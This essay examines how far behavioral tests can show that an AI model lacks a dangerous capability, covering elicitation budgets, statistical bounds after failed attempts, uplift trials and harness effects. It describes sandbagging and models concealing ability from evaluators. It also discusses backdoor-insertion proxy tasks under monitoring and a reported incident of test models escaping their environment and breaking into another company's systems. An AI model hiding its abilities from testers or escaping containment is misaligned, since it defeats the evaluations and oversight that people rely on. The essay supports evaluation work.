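# Certifying that a neural network lacks a dangerous capability from its behavior alone

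## What does it mean to say that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. They run some of these tests themselves and hand others to outside evaluators. The results influence whether they release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Many release decisions depend on the claim that the model cannot do these dangerous things.

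Much of the evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability comes from behavioral tests. In a behavioral, or black-box, test, testers give the model inputs and read only its outputs, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. They do not examine the network's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it computes) or its activations (the intermediate values that appear as it runs). How much these tests can establish depends first on what we mean when we say a model "cannot" do something.

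### Success and failure as evidence

If a model finds and exploits a software flaw during a test, that demonstrates it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that completing a task establishes that a model has the capability. This is true only if the task is too hard to complete by luck or memory. A model may choose correctly among four options by guessing or because the question was in its training data, but a working attack on an unfamiliar system is very hard to produce by accident.

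A failure has many more possible explanations than a success. The model may be unable to do the task. It may have refused because its developer trained it to decline such requests, or it may have had a poor prompt or lacked a tool that the task requires. It may also have been sandbagging, which means performing below its ability in a way that misleads the testers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also lists unstable text generation, ambiguous wording and errors in the software that extracts the answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

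One example can prove that a model has a capability, but proving that it lacks one requires showing that every way of eliciting it fails, and testers only ever try some of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### Capability and propensity

Refusals show a model's propensity, which is what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. This is a different property from its capability, which is what it can do under some specified prompting, tools, training and budget. If a model declines a hundred requests for malicious code, those refusals are almost no evidence of whether it could write the code, and a determined user will try to persuade it to.

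A model can have a dangerous capability without being disposed to act harmfully, or the reverse. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that a model may be dangerous while obeying its user perfectly, since the user may be malicious. A model can also have both properties. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The episode showed that the models were capable of such an attack and were disposed to carry it out while pursuing a test score.

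Testers who want to measure capability therefore try to remove the effect of propensity. One way is to test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply and never trained to refuse harmful requests. If that version fails, refusal is a less likely explanation, but poor prompting, missing tools or sandbagging could still be the cause.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define three useful terms in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. The definitions are informal because the researchers knew of no rigorous ones. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to exhibit the capability. The capability is *hidden* from a given party, such as the developer or an auditor,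 if such a prompt exists but that party does not know it. A capability can be hidden without anyone having hidden it on purpose, although the researchers built models with deliberately locked skills to study the problem.

Much depends on the word "reasonable", which excludes prompts that supply the capability themselves. In Greenblatt and colleagues' example of translating single French words into English, a prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator but may not contain a French–English dictionary. Many prompts fall between these two. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, describe a model that can add and that learns to multiply from a prompt explaining, with worked cases, how to build multiplication out of addition. They regard it as an open question whether the prompt revealed a skill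 or taught one.

Anwar and colleagues also distinguish between claiming that a capability is completely absent from a model, partially present, or robustly present. One way to define partial presence is over a set of inputs. A model *f* has the capability over a domain *A* if, on the inputs in *A*, it approximates *g*, the function that performs the task correctly. It may well fail outside *A*. The boundaries of *A* can be odd. They cite research in which GPT-4 counted markedly worse when the right answer was a number that seldom occurs in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100. A person who can count to 100 can also count to 83, so human intuition is a poor guide to where a model succeeds. A tester who samples a few inputs and sees only failures may have sampled outside that region. Anwar and colleagues list how to prove absence without testing every possible input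 as an unsolved research question.

### Absence within a budget

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of possession leaves out capabilities that a user could bring out by fine-tuning (training the model further on their own examples). *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (directly adjusting the model's internal activations) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By this usage, a model counts as lacking a dangerous capability even if it could acquire it in an afternoon of cheap training. This convention may be sensible for studying how models learn, but it would be a bad one for deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

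A usable claim of absence specifies the effort it covers, in the form *no method within budget B reaches score s on task T*. The budget includes everything someone might spend on the attempt, such as prompts, tools, repeated tries, training data, computing power, expertise and time. Let V(B) be the best score that any method within B achieves. The model lacks the capability, relative to B, exactly when V(B) is below s. Testers observe only v, the best score they obtain themselves, which is no higher than V(B) as long as they stay within B and random variation is small. The difference V(B) − v is the elicitation gap, where "elicitation" means getting a model to show its best performance. If v reaches s, the claim of absence is false. If v falls short, the claim is true only if the gap is smaller than the distance from v to s, which testers cannot determine from v alone.

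A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, so V(B) never falls as B grows. A model that lacks a capability under one budget therefore also lacks it under any smaller budget, but not necessarily under a larger one. This matters because the people who might misuse a model have very different budgets.

Suppose that T is a set of hacking exercises, the passing score s is 50 percent, and three people have different access to the same model. The first uses the company's API, which lets outsiders send prompts to a model on the company's servers. This user can write clever prompts and wrap the model in a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, and scores 20 percent at best. The second is a business customer with fine-tuning access, who can also train the model on solved exercises and reaches 55 percent. The third holds the weights, either because the developer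 published them or because a thief copied them. This person can train the model for as long as the money lasts, without the company monitoring it, and reaches 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The claim "this model lacks the capability" is true for the API user and false for the other two, even though all three start with the same model.

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to claim that the model lacks a capability, because anyone with a copy can apply new training methods and better harnesses developed after release. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers can rerun its tests as these methods appear and withdraw access if necessary. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer withdraw access, so its claim has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

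An unlimited budget, however, makes the claim useless, because with enough data and computing power a person can train almost any network to do almost anything. The result would reflect the training more than the model. The risk depends on whether starting from this model saves the actor much effort. CSIS describes a ladder on which each actor already has some rungs, such as expertise, money, equipment or materials, and says the evaluator should ask which missing rungs the model supplies. The same model may therefore give little help to a novice without a laboratory but a good deal to a trained team that has one.

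A report that a model failed a test is therefore incomplete unless it describes how testers tried to elicit the capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI performance, argues that a capability claim without these elicitation conditions is a claim about only one testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that providers publish results as lower bounds on capability, along with the elicitation conditions.

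### What testers have access to

Testers also have limited resources, and their access to the model is a large part of them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access outside evaluators may receive into three levels.

| Level | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs. In fuller versions, also read the model's raw reasoning, query a helpful-only version or earlier training checkpoints, and switch off safety classifiers (filters that screen prompts and answers) |
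| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on the tester's own data, see the probability of each output token, and observe some internal activations |
| White-box | Also see and change all activations, use gradients (the signals that drive training), and fine-tune toward an objective of the tester's choosing |

Black-box access therefore covers more than the name suggests. A tester who reads the reasoning of a helpful-only model with the filters off is still reading outputs. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the tester needs grey-box access to change the weights but afterwards looks only at behavior. Such a test measures the model *after that training*. That is what one needs to know about a customer who could do the same, but it is less direct evidence of what the original model would do if prompted.

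Support for a negative claim depends heavily on how the evaluator's access to the model compares with the actor's. An evaluator with only the public API has no basis for saying what a customer who can fine-tune the model could achieve. A competent team with a helpful-only model and no filters, however, should get more out of it than an ordinary API user who has to get around refusals and filters. In practice, outside evaluators often get less access than they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access frequently stops at the black-box API and depends on the developer's discretion. Time is also short. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about one week.

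### From a test score to a claim about harm

Even a perfect measurement of a model's performance on a test covers only the test, while the decision to release the model depends on what it will do in the world. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a blog post by Joshua Clymer published by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, sets out the steps between the two. Clymer grants that he cannot precisely distinguish skills from propensities, so he uses a practical definition in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score a model will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

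The developer first specifies a *risk metric*. In Clymer's worked example, a company lets an untrusted model write software, and the metric is the number of backdoors (concealed ways into a program) that the model inserts into the company's code. Measuring this directly would be dangerous, so the developer constructs a *proxy task*, a safe task that resembles the dangerous activity or contains its easier parts. In the example, the proxy is a set of programming problems on which the model tries to insert backdoors under monitoring. During *elicitation*, a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks they can devise. Finally, the developer *extrapolates*, using statistics and deliberately pessimistic assumptions to estimate how many backdoors the model might insert in a real deployment.

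A negative conclusion can go wrong at any of these points. The metric may omit the route to harm that an attacker would take. The proxy may require something that the real task does not, so a model that fails the proxy could still manage the real task. The red team may be less inventive than the attackers. Clymer treats this last problem as the most tractable, because evaluators can compare the red team's people and resources with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. But no red team can represent the entire machine learning research community, which is in effect the adversary once the weights are public.

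In biology, extrapolating from test results to real-world ability looks like the weakest step. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI help had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Performance on written tasks can evidently differ a lot from performance in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether current chemical and biological evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

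### Lower bounds and the exception for weaker actors

Clymer's definition requires an upper bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that behavioral tests can establish only lower bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's best performance. Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaws. When a different team gave the same model a better harness, the figure rose to 71 percent on a single attempt. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may show only parts of a dangerous skill in testing and pick up the rest during use, from material in its context. They think more thorough testing would not remove the limit.

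Barnett and Thiergart nonetheless make an exception for human misuse, which matters a good deal for release decisions. In that case, evaluators only have to find the capabilities that attackers could find. If a well-equipped team fails to cause harm with the model, and the likely attackers are less capable than that team, its failure is evidence that the attackers would fail too. This requires that evaluators keep an advantage, such as helpful-only models or fine-tuning that attackers lack. The weights must also stay secure, since theft or publication would remove that advantage. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a nation-state. As of 2024, they also thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing important threats or failing to bring out models' full capabilities.

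The two positions are closer than they look because they concern different budgets. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no finite set of failures bounds V(B) when B includes every possible method. Clymer's upper bound applies to a named actor in a fixed deployment, and it rests on a judgment that the testers searched at least as well as that actor would. That judgment may be well founded, but it comes from comparing the testers' people, tools and time with the actor's, not from the test scores.

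Part of the exception has also become harder to rely on in cybersecurity. Barnett and Thiergart suggested that sophisticated attackers might not bother to elicit much from a model that does not far exceed human ability, since they could do the work themselves. But according to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models in the July 2026 incident exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and moved across systems on their own.

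The exception covers misuse by people, but not a model that conceals its own ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal argument for why. If a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and knows how the evaluator perceives them, it can answer as a weaker model would. If the imitation is exact, no behavioral test can distinguish the two. Mahran concludes that a safety argument from behavior alone has to assume the model's cooperation. However, the theorem allows any reply that the model's distinctions would permit, without considering whether a real model could compute a flawless imitation of a weaker one across thousands of test items. It therefore shows that testers cannot rule out concealment by logic alone, but gives little evidence of how likely concealment is in any existing model.

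## How much do failed attempts prove?

Suppose a model is not concealing anything, and testers run it 100 times on one task, with one harness and one way of writing prompts. It fails every time. Conditions for showing that a model lacks a capability are rarely better than these, but the model may still have some chance of succeeding on the next attempt. The failures only limit how large that chance can plausibly be.

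Testers can establish little more than such a limit. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution that gives almost every possible continuation at least a tiny weight. Its chance of producing a given answer is therefore rarely exactly zero, and the claim worth testing is that its success rate lies below some threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026) treats this claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers choose a threshold p₀ and suppose that the model's true success rate p is at least p₀. They conclude that p is below p₀ only if their results would be very unlikely on that supposition, which by convention means a probability of 5 percent or less.

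### The bound after n failures

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attempts fail, testers can set an upper bound on the success rate such that any higher rate would produce n straight failures less than 5 percent of the time. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general formula for this bound, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the risk of error that testers accept, and credits it to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. When α is 0.05, the bound is approximately 3/n once n is larger than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same approximation to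 surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 2.95 percent, so the failures exclude only success rates above about 3 percent. The 95 percent is how often the method gives a bound that holds. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 3 percent may be different, because it also depends on what was known about the model beforehand.

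A user can try more than once, so a success rate of 3 percent per attempt understates their chance of eventually succeeding. Someone who makes m attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is at the upper bound, this equals 1 − 0.05^(m/n), where n is the number of attempts the testers made. A user who also makes n attempts then has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

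| Failures in testing | Highest rate not excluded | Chance of success at that rate, 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be far lower. But a claim that the capability is absent has to hold even in the worst case the evidence allows. To show that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 failures and no successes. To show that a user with 100 tries has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding, they need about 5,800 failures and no successes, or 58 failures per try.

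Repeated attempts help a user only if the user can tell which one worked. In hacking this is often easy, because the attacker can see whether they got into the system. In biology, checking whether a set of instructions is right may take weeks of laboratory work, so 100 different answers from a model may help the user little more than one would.

A single success doesn't always disprove the claim being tested. One success in 100 attempts disproves "the model cannot do this", but it raises the upper bound on the success rate only to about 4.7 percent, so "the model does this less than 5 percent of the time" is still supported. Statistical methods can't determine what rate is acceptable, because that depends on how many people will try, how often, and how much harm one success would do.

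### Power and early stopping

A test can be too small to support its conclusion whatever the result. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a model's success rate is below 1 percent, testers need at least 299 attempts. If they make only 100, they cannot rule out rates of up to 3 percent, even if every attempt fails. The test then has zero power, meaning that it has no chance of confirming the claim when the claim is true.

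A test with the minimum number of attempts can still have low power. If the true success rate is 0.5 percent, half the threshold, the chance of 299 straight failures is only 22 percent, so testers will usually see at least one success and be unable to confirm a true claim. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, they will confirm it 74 percent of the time. They can do better by making more attempts and allowing a few successes. A run of 628 attempts with no more than two successes also supports the claim, and a model with a true rate of 0.1 percent passes that test 97 percent of the time.

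Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests and power curves of this kind and apply them to published evaluation data. They find that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability is absent are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well lack those capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to establish this reliably.

The problem gets worse as harmful outputs get rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how well a test of 520 prompts with no harmful output separates a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate half as high. It uses a halving because safety reports most commonly claim a reduction of that size. The result is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the chance they give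 the higher one from 50 percent to about 44 percent. Reducing the ratio from 0.77 to 0.05 would take about 6,000 prompts with no harmful output.

Testers can save attempts by stopping early, but they can't simply stop whenever the results look good, since each extra look gives luck another opportunity to produce a pass. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets testers look after every attempt without losing control of the error rate. They choose two rates to compare, such as p₀ = 1 percent and p₁ = 0.1 percent, and keep a running score. After n attempts with S successes, the score is:

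S × log(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) × log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

With these rates, each failure adds about 0.009 to the score and each success subtracts 2.3, so one success cancels about 254 failures. Testers accept the lower rate if the score reaches 2.94 and the higher rate if it falls to −2.94, which keeps both kinds of error near 5 percent. If the model never succeeds, they finish after 326 attempts. If its true rate is 0.1 percent, they need about 390 attempts on average, compared with 628 for the fixed test above. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction for their own sequential procedure, which needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

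This efficiency depends on choosing the two rates well. A model whose rate lies between them can pass far more than 5 percent of the time, so if testers can tolerate a rate of only 0.5 percent, setting the higher rate at 1 percent is too lax. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, likewise advises setting both rates more conservatively than the acceptable threshold.

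### Testing many capabilities at once

Developers usually test a model for many dangerous capabilities, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of tests. Suppose a model sits exactly at the threshold on 20 capabilities and testers run an independent test for each, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly clearing the model on each test. The chance that they wrongly clear it on at least one capability is 64 percent.

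The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests gets 0.25 percent. The number of failures needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, so the bound on each capability goes from about 3/n to about 6/n. To get the same bound as before, testers need twice as many attempts per capability, not 20 times as many. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover the Simes correction, which ranks the tests by the strength of their evidence and applies the Bonferroni standard only to the strongest, with progressively looser standards for the rest. It is less demanding but relies on assumptions about how the results of the different tests are related.

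A developer needs to correct for running multiple tests if it publishes a separate verdict on each capability, but not if it releases the model only when it passes all 20 tests. In the second case, releasing a model with a capability above its threshold requires an error on that capability's test, and the chance of that error is at most 5 percent.

### Attackers choose their inputs

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent and come from the same distribution as the attempts that matter. Both assumptions are often false for language models.

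If 1 in every 100 prompts always got the model to complete a task and the rest never did, testers who tried 100 prompts at random would have a 37 percent chance of missing all the working ones. Testers who ran one randomly chosen prompt 100 times would have a 99 percent chance of seeing only failures, because the repetitions wouldn't test any other prompts. An attacker who found a working prompt, or copied one from an online forum, would succeed every time, so the average success rate of 1 percent would hardly matter to them.

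Barnett and Thiergart therefore limit statistical predictions to tasks that come from the same set as the tests. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study mathematically when a subset of tests can support a guarantee over a whole family of tasks. They find that the number of tests needed for a guarantee across several environments at once depends on a statistical distance between those environments. This result suits a tester who can list the environments in advance, but a determined attacker looks for one that is not on the list.

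Running more attempts also doesn't correct a fault that affects all of them. If the harness lacks a tool that the task requires, the model will fail all 30,000 attempts just as it would fail 100, and the calculated bound will be far too low.

### Forecasting rare successes

Testers can learn more from each failure by measuring how close it came to success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one output sampled from that prompt shows the behavior. Two prompts may both fail on the first try even though one would work once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. At large scale, most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

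The method estimates how high those probabilities will go as the number of prompts grows. The researchers measure the elicitation probability q of each test prompt, either by sampling many outputs or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. They convert each q to a score, −log(−log q), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare maxima, suggests that the highest scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that exceed them. The researchers fit this line and extend it to estimate rarer scores. For example, they can use 1,000 prompts to estimate the score that only 1 prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

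To check these forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only model write requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts for the worst single request were that close 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other forecasts must often have been far off. The method underestimated the worst case 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

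Across many requests, the chance of at least one harmful output can be high even if each one rarely works. An attacker who can easily send many poor prompts may therefore not need a good one.

This method improves on counting failures, but it does less for claims about capability than for claims about refusals. In the misuse experiments, the main uncertainty was how often a model would reveal information, and most measurements tracked the probability of one specific text. A small but measurable probability of success is harder to define for a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps, and sampling enough complete attempts would be expensive. The forecasts also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. They expect the method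 to extend to billions of queries but did not check this because generating that many would have been too expensive.

### Earlier results from safety-critical software

Engineers faced a similar problem when computers took over critical functions in aircraft and nuclear plants. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long black-box testing would take to confirm such a rate. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear, on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years.

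Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways to avoid so much testing. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Based on data from one experimental program, finding the last bug that needed fixing would have taken about 340,000 years. Another was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could establish independence by experiment at such low rates, because observing the joint failures would take centuries.

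Evaluators can make the same mistake when they divide a dangerous project into steps. If a model succeeds at each of three steps 1 percent of the time, multiplying the rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of completing the project. But if the same unusual prompt leads the model to succeed at all three steps, it completes the whole project 1 percent of the time.

Language models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because testers can run many copies in parallel and do not have to wait for events in real time. Collecting 30,000 answers to short questions is affordable. Collecting 30,000 attempts at a hacking exercise that takes hours is much less affordable, and running 30,000 laboratory trials with human participants is infeasible. Looking back at their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheaper computing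 had made very long software tests feasible. The main doubt then shifted to whether testers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging whether an output was correct. They also objected to readers who claimed they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required.

### What testers believed beforehand

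The earlier paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), used Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. It showed that, for an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50 percent chance of running for another t hours without failing. Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more. Similarly, after 100 failed attempts to elicit a capability from a language model, there is about an even chance that at least one of the next 100 will succeed. This is lower than the 95 percent in the table because it averages over all the plausible success rates, while the table uses the highest rate that the test doesn't rule out.

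The answer can depend heavily on what testers believe before the test. Suppose they think a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it entirely, and that if it has the capability, every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After 100 failures, they should be 99 percent confident that the capability is absent. If they instead assume that the capability, when present, would show itself only once in 1,000 attempts, the same 100 failures should raise their confidence in its absence from 50 percent to only 52 or 53. Testers who disagree about what 100 failures prove may therefore disagree about how readily a capability would show itself if the model had it.

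Littlewood and Strigini insisted that strong prior beliefs need a scientific basis. In one of their examples, an engineer needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, and so essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts. Even a perfect record with earlier products gives limited support. If a method has succeeded all ten times it was used, and there is no other information, their formula gives a probability of 11/12 that it will succeed the next time. The remaining 8 percent chance of failure is high for a method used to certify that a model can't help with a biological weapon.

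### A null result from a laboratory trial

The laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which found no significant effect from AI help, is the most substantial public evidence on whether models help beginners with laboratory work, but its size limits which effects it can rule out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 people with little laboratory experience to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and an introduction to using language models, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

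Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with models either more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three quarters.

The interval is so wide because few people finished. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the sequence. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, they calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

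Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they added after the fact. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the Bayesian model's assumptions are right, access is unlikely to multiply the success rate by more than about 2.6 on average. The interval still includes a doubling, no effect, and a modest hindrance. It also describes an average across novices, so it does not rule out a much larger benefit for a few people who are unusually good at using language models.

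Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. Participants in the model group were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend making such studies stricter by deciding beforehand on the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern and recruiting enough people to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting it. If researchers find no significant difference, they should run an equivalence test, which supports a claim of safety only if the data exclude effects outside limits set in advance. The paper gives a fivefold uplift as an example of a level of concern. Hong and colleagues' interval for the core sequence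 would exclude a fivefold increase but not a twofold one, so whether their trial is reassuring depends on which increase would be a concern.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want lenient corrections for multiple testing in uplift trials, and they suggest reporting both corrected and uncorrected results. An uplift trial starts from the hypothesis that the model gives no help, so a strict correction makes it harder to detect a danger. The case for Bonferroni above applies to tests that start from the hypothesis that the capability is present, where a strict correction makes it harder to declare the model safe.

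Even a much larger version of the trial would have covered only novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, or what people could do with tools built around the models. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to analyze.

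## How far does a measured capability depend on the testers' effort?

The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial might have done better with more training in how to use the models, which would have changed the result even though the models were the same. Most test scores depend on testers' choices in this way. With the weights fixed, a score can change with the prompt's wording and worked examples, the tools and harness, the number of attempts, the length of the reasoning, the total computing budget, and whether the model refuses. Testers can also train the model on the task, which sometimes brings out skills that no prompt does.

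### Prompts, tools and harnesses

The jump from 5 to 71 percent that Barnett and Thiergart cite comes from Project Naptime, a harness that Glazunov and Brand (2024) described for Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. They tested it on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, which includes programs with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write more data to a block of memory than it can hold. In Meta's original format, the model was given the program's source code and had to reply with only an answer. Naptime let it reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. Software then checked whether the answer worked.

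The benchmark gives credit for partial solutions, so these figures are average scores and not shares of flaws exploited:

| Model | Original format, 1 attempt | Original format, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

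Repeated attempts in the original format would not have revealed what GPT-4 Turbo could do. All its successes there were partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at about 0.5. The same harness barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, which suggests that the harness was not simply solving the tasks for the model.

Gemini 1.5 Flash did badly at first because the researchers hadn't told it that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. When they added one sentence saying so to the prompt, its best-of-20 score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72. Without that change, the low score would have looked like a lack of ability.

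More effort can also inflate a score. On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with 20 attempts, but 0.55 after the researchers removed an unintended shortcut from the test programs.

Barnett and Thiergart thought newer models might rely less on harnesses, although they were very unsure. Results from 2026 show that the harness can still matter a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3 percent on the public games under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, the same model scored 38.3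 percent and wrote a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the benchmark's organizers later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that at the maximum reasoning setting, OpenAI's newer model scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 98.6 percent on one that preserves reasoning and summarizes long histories. The second harness's headline score, 99.9 percent, came from a different reasoning setting. At the maximum setting, the higher-scoring run cost about $17,000 and the lower-scoring one $26,000, so testers could have spent more and still gotten the much lower score. ARC-AGI-3 also scores models on how few moves they need, so 62.7 percent doesn't mean that Astra failed 37 percent of the games.

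The effect of longer reasoning depended on the harness too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, 17.5 percent at the low setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. On the other harness, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting.

Some harnesses get lower scores because they are slower. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) extended the time limit on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, to as much as 32 times the original, and most of the gap between harnesses disappeared. If this is typical, testers with a mediocre harness can partly make up for it by giving the model more time. But more time can't make up for a test format that withholds something the task requires, as the original CyberSecEval 2 format did.

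### Token budgets

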